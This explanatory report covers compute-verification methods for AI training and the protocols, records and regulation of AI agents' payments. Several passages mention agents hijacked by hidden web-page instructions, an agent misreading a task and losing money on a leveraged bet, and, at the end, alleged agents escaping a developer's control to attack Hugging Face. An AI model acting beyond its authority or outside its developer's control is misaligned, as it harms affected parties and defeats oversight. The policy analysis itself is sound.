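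In the other method, the chips keep records. A chip can hold a secret key and use it to sign a log of the software it ran and the data it processed. The signature would show that the log came from that chip and that nobody had changed it since. Baker and colleagues think this could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of their six methods, since the log could identify the exact model and code. But an inspector would have to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer, and companies might have to replace chips that lack the necessary security.

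Ansari notes that Nvidia's H100 already has counters for the operations it performs, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults and they have little protection against tampering. Purpose-built meters exist only as designs. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and 4 years to develop them, and that it would take another 4 years for enough data centers to have them. Even if work had started in 2026, a regulator could not rely on such meters until about 2032. Ansari argues that the meters don't have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence that an inspector can find.

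### Finding data centers that nobody declared

Meters, probes and signed records are useful only at sites that officials know about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that finding hidden sites is the part of verification most likely to fail as the computing needed for a violation falls.

Satellite images work best for large sites, because large data centers need distinctive cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten put the lower limit at about 10 megawatts, enough to power some 10,000 H100s. In one test, software that looks for data centers in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed every site below that. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and a site with 100 fits into a 12-meter shipping container.

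Satellites are therefore a reasonable way to look for sites at least as large as the example cluster, which can pass the European threshold in about a month. They are much less useful for enforcing the American rule on remote access, which can apply to as few as 758 H100s.

The number of sites to watch also rises steeply if monitoring covers smaller data centers. A 2023 estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite put the number of data centers worldwide at 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Both ranges include data centers that do no AI work. Companies have built many more data centers since 2023, so the current numbers are probably higher.

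Electricity companies' records could help find candidate sites, because a data center uses a lot of power day and night. But so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, and a data center that uses only 0.1 megawatts uses about as much power as many ordinary businesses.

Officials can also work from the number of chips sold. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think researchers could trace much of the remainder, leaving perhaps a million chips unaccounted for. That is about ten times as many as Colossus 1 had in 2024, though there is no reason to think the missing chips are all in one place. They conclude that hiding 100,000 H100s would be difficult, but that nobody can rule out deliberately hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000. *The Closing Window* (2026) adds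 that a developer could spread training across many small sites, which weakens any method that monitors single clusters.

### How many alarms would be real

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if what it looks for is rare. Suppose officials monitor 1,000 permitted runs and 10 undeclared ones, where a "run" is any large job. They have already excluded the training runs that companies declared, since those would trigger the detector too. Suppose also that the detector catches 96 percent of undeclared runs at either of two false-alarm rates.

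| False-alarm rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6 | 10 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 9.6 | 1 | 91% |

At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, about half the companies officials investigated would be innocent. At 0.1 percent, about one in ten would be. A stricter setting usually misses more real cases, but the trade-off can be worth it. With the 87 percent detection rate that Kimpson and colleagues found against the strongest concealment, 90 percent of alarms would still be real at a 0.1 percent false-alarm rate. At Rahman and Tajdari's false-alarm rate of roughly 3 percent, there would be about 31 false alarms for every 10 real ones.

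The share of alarms that are false also depends on how common violations are. With one undeclared run among 1,000 permitted ones, even a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent would produce about one false alarm for each real one. A monitoring system that deters most violations will therefore have a larger share of false alarms than one that deters few.

A regulator also has to specify what the false-alarm rate applies to. The 1 percent rate in the simulation of facility power applied to each five-minute reading, and there are 288 of those in a day. At that rate, a data center that only served customers would set off about three false alarms a day, and 1,000 such sites nearly 2,900. The researchers therefore combined the readings into one decision per run. The combined test raised false alarms in 3 of 2,000 simulated day-long runs without large-scale training, or 0.15 percent.

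With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per site, monitoring 1,325 data centers would produce about one false alarm, and monitoring 30,000 would produce about 30. At 1 percent, there would be about 13 and 300. A small inspectorate could probably investigate 13 sites properly, but not 300. A rule that covers only large sites would therefore be easier to enforce, even if the meters cost nothing.

### What happens after an alarm

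Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which prompts questions but does not prove a violation. The operator may have made a mistake in its declaration or changed its plans. Officials would first ask for an explanation and the relevant records, and might then visit the site, subject to the law on inspection warrants. Baker and colleagues suggest that officials could presume a violation, as nuclear inspectors sometimes can, if a company refused to cooperate.

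During a visit, inspectors can count chips, look for cables that don't appear on the plans, and check that nobody has moved the meters. But they see the site only as it is that day, so they can't tell what the chips were doing a month earlier unless the company or the chips kept records.

Employees may know what the chips did and why, which no meter can measure, and they may know about a second site that satellites have missed. An inspector can interview several employees separately and look for contradictions, and a whistleblower program lets employees come forward before anyone else suspects a problem. Interviews and whistleblower programs don't require new technology, so a government could set up both long before it had reliable meters.

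These methods depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are to the company. Large training runs have usually needed many engineers, which makes them hard to keep secret. As AI agents take over more of the research, companies may need fewer engineers, and the chance that someone will report an undeclared run may fall too.

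## How AI agents pay and what records each method leaves

An AI agent's payment always leaves a record, because someone has to move the money. A card company or a company that holds stablecoins may keep the record, or it may exist only on a public blockchain.

Suppose a café owner asks an agent to find out what nearby cafés pay in rent, and the agent buys the figures from a company for $2. An investigator looking into the purchase later might want to know the owner's name, which agent paid, how much it paid, what it bought, and what the owner had told it to do.

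### Paying by card with the owner's permission

An agent can use a person's card without ever seeing the number. Hill, in *Giving agents the ability to pay*, describes how this works in Link, a wallet service from the payments company Stripe. The café owner first connects the agent to a Link account that already has a card in it. The purchase then takes six steps:

1. The agent asks the seller's server for the data. The server answers with the web's status code 402, "Payment Required", and its price.
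2. The agent sends Link a spend request with the amount and a written explanation.
3. The owner reads the request and approves it with a passkey, a fingerprint or a face scan.
4. Link gives the agent a shared payment token, which stands in for the card and has a spending limit and an expiry date.
5. The agent passes the token to the seller, whose server asks Stripe to charge it.
6. The seller sends the data and a receipt.

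The seller's side of this exchange follows the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP). Stripe wrote MPP with Tempo, a blockchain for stablecoin payments, according to Stripe's *MPP*. The protocol standardizes the request, the payment and the receipt for both cards and stablecoins, so the payment method determines what the seller learns about the payer. If a seller has only an ordinary card form, Link gives the agent a one-time card number instead.

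Link has the fullest record of the purchase, covering the owner, the connected agent, the amount and the stated purpose. But the agent writes the statement of purpose. In a sample request from Link, that text says the user started the purchase through a shopping assistant, and Link has no other evidence of that. The owner's original instruction stays with whoever runs the agent.

Stripe's records also show which payments came through MPP. According to MPP's seller guide, *Stripe*, the protocol's standard software labels each one as a machine payment by default. A seller can overwrite that label. When an agent instead types a one-time card number into an ordinary form, the seller may have no sign that a program made the purchase.

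In November 2026, customers still had to approve each purchase, according to Stripe's *Link Agent Wallet*. Hill writes that Stripe plans to let customers set spending limits and choose when an agent can buy without asking. Link's record would then show that the customer had approved a limit, which is weaker evidence about any one purchase than approval of the purchase itself.

### Paying from a stablecoin wallet that a company holds

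Cards don't suit very small payments. According to Stripe's *Machine payments*, the minimum is 50 cents for a card payment through MPP and one cent for a stablecoin payment. The café owner's agent could use either for a $2 purchase, but an agent that buys single answers for a few cents each needs stablecoins.

An agent paying in stablecoin would most likely use x402, a protocol that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase started. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls it the most widely deployed protocol for agents' payments. The seller answers the agent's first request with code 402, the stablecoin it accepts and its wallet address. The agent then asks the company that holds the owner's wallet to sign an authorization for a $2 transfer. Fireblocks, which holds digital assets for businesses, offers such a signing service and describes it in its *x402 protocol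 reference*.

The agent sends the signature to the seller. The seller forwards it to a facilitator, a company that checks the signature, submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the network's fee. The stablecoin moves, and the seller releases the data.

Anyone can now read the two wallet addresses, the amount and the time on the public ledger. The facilitator may also learn what the agent bought, because OKX's *Common Data Structures* allows the message that the seller forwards to include the web address and a description of the data. In PayAI's version of the x402 specification, the confirmation the seller receives identifies the payer only by a wallet address. To link that address to the café owner, an investigator would have to ask the wallet company.

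An x402 signature proves that whoever controls the wallet's key authorized a payment of a specific amount to a specific recipient. It does not establish who controls the key, what the owner wanted, or whether the seller delivered.

### Paying from a self-hosted wallet

With a self-hosted wallet, the steps are the same except that the agent, or software on the owner's computer, signs the transfer, so an investigator has no wallet company to ask about the payer. The ledger entry looks the same as one from a company-held wallet, so the investigator can't tell from the entry alone whether any company knows who the payer is.

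The seller may be easier to identify than the buyer. A business has to apply to accept stablecoins through Stripe, which converts the payments to ordinary money in the seller's account. An investigator could therefore learn who sold the rent figures without learning who bought them.

| Fact | Card through Link | Company-held wallet | Self-hosted wallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's name | Link and the card issuer | The wallet company, if it checks | Perhaps nobody else |
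| Which agent paid | Link | The wallet company, if each agent has its own wallet or login | Whoever runs the agent |
| Amount | Link, the card issuer, Stripe and the seller | Everyone | Everyone |
| What the agent bought | Link and the seller | The seller, perhaps the facilitator | The seller, perhaps the facilitator |
| The owner's instruction | Whoever runs the agent; Link has the agent's explanation and the owner's approval | Whoever runs the agent | Whoever runs the agent |

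The agent may be run by a large AI company that keeps detailed logs or by the café owner on their own laptop. With either kind of stablecoin wallet, no one else needs to receive the instruction.

### Signed proof of what the owner allowed

Two newer designs are meant to fill in the last row of the table. Google led development of the first, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which works with any payment method. Its central document is a mandate, a signed statement of what the agent may buy or pay for.

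In AP2's autonomous mode, the café owner first approves an open mandate. It might allow the agent to buy rent figures from any of three sellers, today only, for up to $5. The approval screen must run on ordinary code, without a language model. The mandate includes the agent's public key, so another agent can't use it.

When the agent finds the $2 data, the seller signs a description of the sale. The agent then signs two closed mandates, one for the purchase and one for the payment. The seller checks the purchase mandate against the owner's limits, and the companies that handle the payment check the payment mandate. The payment mandate contains a hash of the seller's description, so nobody can later match the payment to a different purchase.

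A complete set of mandates and receipts would prove that someone approved the limits and that the purchase fell within them, but it might not include the owner's own words. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the agent drafts the mandates after working out what the user wants, and the protocol doesn't cover how the agent works this out. An investigator might find that the owner had approved $5 for rent figures, but not whether the agent had understood the task.

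AP2 also doesn't specify how long companies keep the mandates or how anyone retrieves them. The seller can supply the purchase mandate in a dispute, and the payment companies can supply the payment mandate. The shopping agent is the only party that may be able to supply both. An investigator who doesn't trust the agent therefore has to get the two mandates from different companies and match them.

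Mastercard built the second design, Verifiable Intent, with Google. It links the agent more firmly to a real person, because the chain of signatures begins with a credential that the user's card provider issues. That credential lasts about a year and includes details such as an email address and the last four digits of the card. The user signs the agent's limits, which last between one and 30 days, and the agent signs the final purchase, which is valid for about five minutes. The card network sees the payment details, and the seller sees the order.

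Software can enforce only some of the limits. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026) lists the amount and the seller as limits that software can check, but treats descriptions such as brand and color as background information. If the café owner's agent bought last year's rents by mistake, from an approved seller and for less than $5, the purchase might pass every check, though the mistake would be easier to prove afterward.

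Verifiable Intent was still a draft in April 2026, and it does not cover dispute resolution or compliance with financial regulations. Agent Pay, a separate Mastercard product, verifies that the buyer authorized the agent and makes the seller and card issuer aware of the transaction, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership*.

These signatures could matter a great deal in a dispute over who pays for an agent's mistake. But Klungness, Rosenthal and colleagues point out in *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?* that neither courts nor regulators have tested them yet.

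### Signatures and registries that identify the agent

Visa designed its Trusted Agent Protocol to let sellers check whether a program on their website is a genuine shopping agent. An agent that Visa has approved signs each request it makes to a seller's site. The signature includes the time and a session number, and is valid only for that website and that action, such as browsing or paying. The seller looks up the agent's public key and uses it to check the signature.

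With the consumer's consent, the agent can also pass on an email address, a phone number, a loyalty number or a reference to a saved card. The seller of the rent figures could then learn more about the café owner than from a Link token.

Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025) describes the signature as proof that the agent is legitimate and has the user's permission, but the proof of permission is weaker than in AP2. Visa's launch announcement (2025) lists three kinds of information that the agent sends: its intention to browse or buy, whether the seller already knows the customer, and optional payment details. None of these is a statement from the customer about what the agent may do, so the seller has to trust that the approved agent is behaving properly.

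Visa's system needs a registry that matches agents with their public keys, and Visa decides which agents to approve. ERC-8004, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, instead uses public registries of agents that no single company controls. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, found that few people were using the standard in early 2026. An entry in such a registry can help a seller recognize an agent it has dealt with before. But the entry doesn't have to contain the legal name of the agent's owner, and an agent can pay from a wallet that isn't in the registry.

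None of these protocols automatically sends a record to a government. AP2's mandates, Visa's signatures and Stripe's payment records stay with the companies involved unless a separate law makes a company report them or an investigator asks for them. x402 payments appear on a public ledger that anyone, including officials, can read.

### How much agents actually spend

Ling and colleagues used the ledger to make the first large count of x402 payments. They covered 280 days, up to June 23, 2026, on Base, a blockchain that carries many of these payments, and found 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million, about 32 cents each on average.

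Most of these were not purchases from an independent seller. The researchers traced where each wallet's money came from and where it went, then grouped wallets that appeared to belong together.

| Type of payment | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious: a wallet paid itself, or the money never left a closed group | 21% | 54% |
| Internal: between linked wallets, though some money left the group | 64% | 17% |
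| Unexplained: to a wallet with no detected link to the payer | 15% | 29% |

Three wallets paid themselves 27 million times in November 2025, then stopped within two seconds of each other. In a large internal group, an operator put $40 or $50 into each of 337 wallets. The wallets made 31.6 million payments to a central wallet, which returned 98 percent of the money to the operator.

Such payments cost the operator almost nothing because the facilitators pay the network fees, which came to a fraction of a cent per payment. Operators also have a reason to make them because public rankings list services by number of transactions. The largest facilitator began charging a fee on January 1, 2026, and the daily count fell by about 684,000. Some of the big groups were shutting down that month, so the fee may not explain the whole decline.

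Ling and colleagues estimate that real spending was between $188,000 and $20.3 million for the whole period, or about $670 to $72,000 a day. The lower figure includes only payments to services in Coinbase's public catalog from payers with no detected link to the service. The upper figure includes every payment they couldn't prove was fictitious. The catalog makes supply look larger than it is. Its 25,163 listings for Base led to just 811 wallets, of which 249 had ever earned $10.

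The range is wide partly because an internal payment can be made on behalf of a real customer. A company that holds wallets for its customers' agents may fund them all from one account, and on the ledger this looks the same as an operator paying itself. The researchers therefore don't accuse the internal groups of faking demand.

Outsiders can't make a similar count for cards, because the networks' records are private. According to The Paypers, Mastercard's chief executive, Michael Miebach, told investors after the third quarter of 2026 that agents' purchases were growing every week but were not yet significant. In mid-November Visa was still expanding a program in which more than 140 participants prepare for and test payments by agents, according to Business News This Week's *Visa Advances Global Agentic Commerce*.

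People Matters' *The next money war is here* cites an industry projection that agents' commerce will reach $3 trillion to $5 trillion a year by 2030. Even the upper estimate for x402 on Base is only about $26 million a year. The projection covers far more than x402, but a regulator who used it to decide how many staff to hire would be planning for a market that barely exists yet.

### What the public ledger leaves out

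The blockchain has a complete list of transfers, but no transfer carries a mark that identifies it as an x402 payment. The request for data and the 402 reply travel over the ordinary web. What reaches the ledger is a signed stablecoin transfer, and *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) notes that it looks the same as any other transfer of that kind. Someone who wants to count agents' payments has to choose a rule for recognizing them, and the total depends heavily on the rule. Ling and colleagues tried several on the same 280 days:

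| What the rule counts | Total value |
|---|---|
| All transfers by any address that ever submitted a signed payment for someone else | $42.3 billion |
| All signed transfers | $772 million |
| Signed transfers through known x402 facilitators | $44.1 million |
| Those that reached a service in the catalog | $13.3 million |
| Those with no detected link between payer and service | $188,000 |

The broadest rule mostly counts other business by the companies that submit transfers, and its estimate is about 225,000 times as high as the narrowest rule's. Even the second rule's estimate is probably far too high, since 89 percent of its value came from transfers of more than $1,000, which are unlikely to be agents' payments for small amounts of data.

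The address that submits an x402 transfer belongs to the facilitator, so an official who mistook it for the payer's address would attribute nearly two-thirds of all the payments on Base to one company. The payer's address appears in the signed authorization. The person behind it may be a company's customer, an operator with hundreds of wallets, or someone who appears in no company's files.

A signature also does not distinguish an AI agent from simpler software. A script that buys the same price feed every minute signs in the same way as an agent that has compared ten sellers. Timing is at best weak evidence. Ling and colleagues found that the fictitious payers were active almost evenly around the clock, while payers of the catalog's services usually followed a daily rhythm, probably because people were setting the tasks. A detector that took constant activity as a sign of an AI agent would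 therefore flag many scripts that move money in circles and miss agents that follow their owners' daily schedules.

Some purchases never appear individually on the ledger. MPP lets an agent open a session with a seller, set money aside and sign a voucher for each small purchase. The vouchers stay off the blockchain until the seller collects what it is owed. If the café owner's agent bought 200 figures for a cent each, the ledger might contain a single payment of $2.

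Ling and colleagues suggest looking for evidence from outside the ledger to tell a real purchase from a circular one, such as a signed confirmation that the seller delivered. AP2's receipts are similar, but they confirm only that the seller accepted the order, not that the data arrived. An agent can also pay through x402 without using AP2.

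## Identifying who stands behind an agent's payment and reporting it

Laws against money laundering already require many companies that handle agents' payments to identify their customers. But legislators wrote those laws for people. A company can know its customer's name without knowing what the customer's agent is doing, and it may have no duty to report what the agent does.

### Who has to identify customers

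In the United States, banks, money transmitters, and most companies that exchange cryptocurrency or hold it for others must identify their customers. The European Union places similar duties on banks, payment companies, and crypto companies. Both sets of rules broadly follow the standards of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that coordinates rules against money laundering.

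The GENIUS Act of 2025 requires the government to treat American stablecoin issuers as financial institutions, and in 2026 the Treasury proposed rules to carry this out, according to Gibson Dunn's *Mid-Year Developments in Anti-Money Laundering in 2026* (2026). The rules would require issuers to verify the identity of customers who deal with them directly. Someone who buys stablecoins on an exchange isn't a direct customer, so the issuer often wouldn't know who owns the wallet an agent pays from.

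A company that runs AI agents doesn't take on these duties just because its agents can make payments. They may also not apply to a facilitator that only submits signed x402 transfers, since it never holds the customer's money.

The customer may also be a shell company. A federal register was meant to list the owners of such companies, but since March 2025 only foreign companies registered to do business in the United States have had to report to it. An investigator looking for the owners of an American shell company therefore depends mostly on the information its bank collected.

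### What triggers a report

American banks must report a customer's cash transactions when they total more than $10,000 in one business day. Cash means coins and banknotes, so stablecoins don't count. A 2021 law extended a similar duty to businesses that receive more than $10,000 in digital assets, but in January 2024 the tax authority told them not to report these payments until it issues regulations. FATF only asks countries to consider requiring reports of large cash transactions. The EU has no general equivalent, though from July 2027 it will cap most business payments in cash at €10,000.

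In the United States, a bank must file a suspicious activity report when suspicious transactions total at least $5,000, and a money transmitter must file one when they total at least $2,000. The EU and FATF set no minimum.

The Travel Rule requires a company that sends money for a customer to pass details of the payer and payee to the next company in the chain. The American rule applies to transfers of $3,000 or more. FATF lets countries require less information for transfers below 1,000 dollars or euros. The EU has applied its rule to crypto transfers of any size since December 2024. Card purchases are generally exempt.

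The American proposals from early 2026 that Gibson Dunn describes concern who must report and how regulators judge compliance, not these amounts. The Treasury can also temporarily require extra reporting in a particular area. In January it ordered banks and money transmitters in Minnesota to report additional information because of suspected fraud there.

### Twenty thousand payments in a day

Suppose a market research firm's agent buys 20,000 rent figures in one day at $2.50 each, making a payment about every four seconds and spending $50,000 in total. An agent that spent this much would be unusual today, because $50,000 is more than two-thirds of Ling and colleagues' highest estimate of all real daily spending through x402 on Base. The firm and the seller each keep their stablecoins with a wallet company.

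| Duty | One payment of $2.50 | The day's total of $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| US cash report | No | No, because stablecoins aren't cash |
| US suspicious activity report | No, too small on its own | Yes, if the pattern is suspicious |
| EU suspicious activity report | Yes, if suspicious | Yes, if suspicious |
| US Travel Rule | No | No, because no single transfer reaches $3,000 |
| EU Travel Rule for crypto | Yes | Already covers each of the 20,000 transfers |

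Even in Europe, the 20,000 sets of details would go to the seller's wallet company, not the government. No authority on either side of the Atlantic would receive a report unless someone became suspicious.

The firm would still be fairly easy to identify, because it has to put money into the wallet first. If it bought $50,000 of stablecoins on an exchange and moved them to the wallet company in one transfer, the American Travel Rule would apply to that transfer.

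The payment method can also change whether the firm's details must be sent with the payment. If the agent opened a session with the seller and paid with vouchers, the seller might collect the whole $50,000 in one transfer. Because that transfer would be well above $3,000, the firm's details would have to be sent with it, even though the data and the total price would be the same.

A reviewer at the wallet company would have trouble deciding whether the 20,000 payments were suspicious. If the firm secretly owned the seller and the data was worthless, it would have moved $50,000 to another company and obtained a receipt for every $2.50. The transfers would look the same as honest purchases. To tell the difference, a monitoring system would have to link:

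- the 20,000 payments to one another and to the firm
- the firm's other wallets and accounts, including those at other companies
- the agent to the limits that the firm set for it
- the seller to its owner, and to wherever it sends the money next
- each payment to evidence that the data arrived

No single company has all of this. The wallet company can make the first link and perhaps the third. If the firm spread the payments evenly over 26 wallet companies, each would handle about $1,923, just under the $2,000 at which an American money transmitter must report suspicious activity. Opening 26 accounts is tedious for a person, but software can do much of the work.

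American institutions may share information to make the second link. In June 2026 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the Treasury that receives these reports, confirmed that institutions need only suspect fraud or attempted fraud to share information without risking a lawsuit. But sharing is voluntary, and a company that has handled $1,923 of ordinary-looking purchases has no reason to suspect fraud.

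### The know-your-agent proposals

Agents also behave differently from the people whose habits banks' monitoring systems were trained on. In *Looking beyond KYC, banks now need to 'know your agent'*, Gorelov, of the consultancy Klaros Group, gives the example of a customer whose agent checks a bank account every day and moves anything above $2,000 into savings. These constant transfers are harmless, but software that looks for departures from normal human behavior could misclassify them. Gorelov therefore wants banks to verify each agent's origin and owner, assess its risks, and keep monitoring it. Gorelov also thinks American law might already require banks to link every agent to a verified customer.

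Several public bodies took up similar ideas in 2026. In *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note for the International Monetary Fund, Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) write that regulators need to consider the move from know-your-customer to know-your-agent rules. Under such rules, financial agents would have verifiable identities linked to legal entities. A bank would check both the agent's identity and the authority the user gave it.

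Davidovic and Tourpe also want to separate deciding on a payment from carrying it out. A language model can respond differently to the same request, while a payment system has to apply its rules consistently. An agent could propose a payment, but conventional software would check it against fixed rules and execute it. They present the note as a way to frame the questions, not as rules for countries to adopt.

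GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) proposes linking an agent to a legal entity through an "agent mandate credential", which the agent could use to prove which organization it acts for and what that organization allows it to do. GLEIF is a foundation that oversees a worldwide system of identification codes for organizations. The credential would suit the market research firm, which could obtain a code. It would suit a private person's shopping agent less well, because the nearest legal entity might be the company that runs the agent, and a credential naming only that company would leave out the person who wanted the purchase.

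Britain has a plan for standards but has not yet written them. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026), by two senior bankers serving as its independent AI champions, recommends a "trust framework" with three parts: clear liability and ways to settle disputes, standard know-your-agent checks, and common technical standards for authentication between machines. Industry would develop the standards first, with legislation where necessary. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the government has accepted the recommendations, and the Treasury is consulting on payment rules that would cover agents.

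In *Agents of change*, a speech at a European Central Bank forum, Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England raised many of the same problems without using the phrase "know your agent" (Breeden, 2026). She asked how users can securely consent to a series of payments and who should bear the loss when one is wrong or fraudulent. She also warned that AI companies and payment systems might each build protocols that work only with their own partners. If so, a bank might have to check several kinds of agent credentials in different ways.

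Singapore has the most detailed design. In July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore and a group of financial companies published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a framework for checking what an agent is about to do. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* sets out the process:

1. The agent's proposed action goes into a structured record, with the reason for it and the supporting evidence.
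2. The system checks the agent against its entry in a registry.
3. It retrieves the rules that apply, which can come from the law, the institution's own policies or the customer's instructions.
4. It refuses the action, sends it to a person, carries it out, or carries it out and flags it for monitoring.
5. It adds the decision to a log that nobody can alter without leaving evidence.

Mastercard, Visa and the stablecoin issuer Circle are among the companies that contributed examples, according to Fintech News Singapore. But SAFR is voluntary, and Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a sign of what future guidance will require. The log also stays with the institution unless another rule requires it to be handed over.

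### Checking the agent once or checking every payment

A check at registration can be thorough because it happens only once. A bank could take a day to verify the market research firm, learn who built the agent and record its spending limit. All 20,000 payments could then go through without delay, and an investigator would know whom to ask about them later.

However, the result can quickly go out of date. The firm might switch the agent to a new model, or a criminal might hijack it with instructions hidden on a web page. Either way, the agent would still have valid credentials. GLEIF also expects agents to work in groups and create short-lived helpers for small tasks, so their owners may have to issue and cancel credentials constantly. If an outside body had to approve each helper, the approval could take longer than the task.

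A check before each payment can detect new behavior by an agent only if the rules cover that behavior. Suppose an agent makes 20,000 payments of $2.50 in a day. A $5 limit per purchase would allow all of them. A daily limit of $40,000 would stop the agent after 16,000 payments, provided the system kept a running total.

A system can easily check one customer's 20,000 daily payments against fixed rules, but human review of even a small share is slow. If the system referred 1 percent of them to a reviewer who spent five minutes on each, the 200 reviews would take nearly 17 hours. Breeden considers it unrealistic to rely on a person to supervise everything agents do. Davidovic and Tourpe support human approval for large or risky payments but point out that the delay can also do harm, for example when a company needs the money elsewhere that day.

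SAFR can either have the agent produce the record before it acts or have a gateway intercept the agent's outgoing requests. The first method gives the institution the agent's stated reason, but a malfunctioning agent may state a false one. A gateway doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation, but it can't check payments the agent sends by another route, such as a self-hosted wallet.

The two kinds of check work best together, as in SAFR. Without registration, a refused payment may be traceable only to a piece of software. Later checks matter because someone else may have taken control of the agent since the bank verified its owner.

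### Three ways to report agents' payments

A government that wants more information about AI agents' payments could apply existing duties to the person behind the agent, require a label on the payments, or create a separate report for autonomous transactions.

| Design | What officials would learn | Extra reports from the example day |
|---|---|---|
| Existing duties | The customer's name, if someone becomes suspicious | None, unless suspicious |
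| Agent label | Also whether an agent paid, when they ask for the records | None, but 20,000 labeled records |
| Separate report | What each agent spends, even without suspicion | 20,000, or one daily summary |

Existing duties cost the least because the companies, forms and investigators are already in place. Banks would mainly have to adjust their monitoring software. If the software checked each payment separately and wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of them, the honest research firm would set off 20 alerts a day. If it checked each customer's whole day of payments at once and wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of those days, the firm would set off about one alert every three years.

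The penalties that lead banks to over-report can be large. In March 2026 FinCEN fined the brokerage Canaccord Genuity $80 million, partly for failing to report suspicious customers in time. A rule FinCEN proposed in April might reduce the pressure to over-report, because it would let regulators act against an institution with an established program only for "significant or systemic" failures to maintain it.

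Labeling agents' payments would help with false alarms. A payment every four seconds all day is strange for a person but ordinary for an agent, and a bank that knew whether a customer was a person or an agent could compare that customer with similar ones. Some payment companies already have such data. Mastercard describes records that show a seller whether an agent helped with a purchase or made it alone, along with its limits and the contents of the basket.

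A label marking a payment as made by an agent is reliable only if whoever writes it is honest. A seller can overwrite the label that Stripe's payment protocol adds by default, and a criminal has no reason to label payments accurately. If labeled payments attracted more scrutiny, honest customers would also have a reason to leave the label off. A missing label therefore couldn't show that a person made the payment. Regulators would also have to decide how much human approval makes a payment the customer's own, and whether a simple script counts as an agent.

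A separate report would give officials the most data but the least help in choosing what to read. If every x402 payment on Base needed a report, officials would receive about 178 million a year at the rate Ling and colleagues found. That is about seven times the 25 million or so cash and suspicious activity reports that American institutions filed in the 2023 fiscal year, and the reports would cover a market with very little real spending.

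A daily summary for customers whose agents spend more than, say, $10,000 would greatly reduce the number of reports. The research firm would file once a day, and officials could follow the growth of the market. But customers could again split their spending to stay below the threshold, and most customers in the summaries would have done nothing wrong.

For finding criminals, adding a label to what existing duties already require seems more useful for the effort than a new report. The case for reporting is stronger for particular events, such as an agent spending beyond its limits or continuing to pay after its owner cancels its authority. These events should be much rarer than ordinary payments, and a regulator needs to know about them to improve the rules.

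As of early December 2026, no jurisdiction appears to require reports specific to agents' payments, either for each payment or for incidents. The closest proposal is in the UK government's plan, which recommends a shared national collection of AI incidents and near misses in finance. Contributing would be voluntary, and the collection would not identify the companies involved, but financial firms would still have to report serious incidents under their existing duties.

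### Who pays when an agent exceeds its authority

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Fortune*, describes a customer who tells an agent to change $10,000 into Canadian dollars. The agent misreads the task, makes a bet with borrowed money and loses everything. Researchers from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Columbia University and two smaller companies argue that nobody currently has to repay the customer, and propose a new system of financial protection.

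GLEIF is more optimistic about existing law. It thinks the law can assign responsibility and that the main problem is proving what authority the agent had. These views are closer than they seem, because a customer who can't prove that the agent exceeded its authority may get nothing back even if the law is clear.

Davidovic and Tourpe expect liability to depend on whether the agent stayed within its authority and whether its own conduct or its owner's instructions caused the harm. In the simplest case, the research firm allows purchases up to $5 and the agent buys the wrong rent figures for $2.50. Because the purchase was within the limit, the firm will probably bear the loss unless the seller misdescribed the data or the agent's supplier promised to cover mistakes.

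If the agent spends $500 despite a signed limit of $5, the firm has a much better claim, especially against a company that should have checked the limit. But if the limit exists only in a conversation between the firm and its agent, the bank has no way to enforce it.

For an American consumer, what an agent can access may matter more than what the consumer told it to do. If a customer gives someone a card or password, that person's payments generally count as authorized until the customer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. If courts treat agents the same way, the bank may owe the customer nothing when an agent makes a payment against instructions. Gorelov warns that consumers could be left unprotected, though the company that provides the agent might be liable instead.

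Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* explains that under British rules, customers normally have to prove their identity in two independent ways and be told the amount and the payee. A customer who authorizes an agent once and lets it choose what to buy later doesn't know the amount or the payee when authorizing it. The article suggests that the parties define by contract when an agent acts for the customer and how they share losses from its mistakes. Such a contract would bind only those who signed it, and a consumer would have little chance to negotiate.

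### The California suit and the Arizona investigation

Two state actions against OpenAI concern what a developer owes to outsiders when it loses control of its own agents. No customer authorized those agents, so rules about customer consent offer little guidance.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. According to Infobae's *Arizona abrió una investigación penal contra OpenAI por agentes de IA* (2026), the state alleges that about 700 agents carried out about 17,600 actions in the attack over two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 incidents. An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

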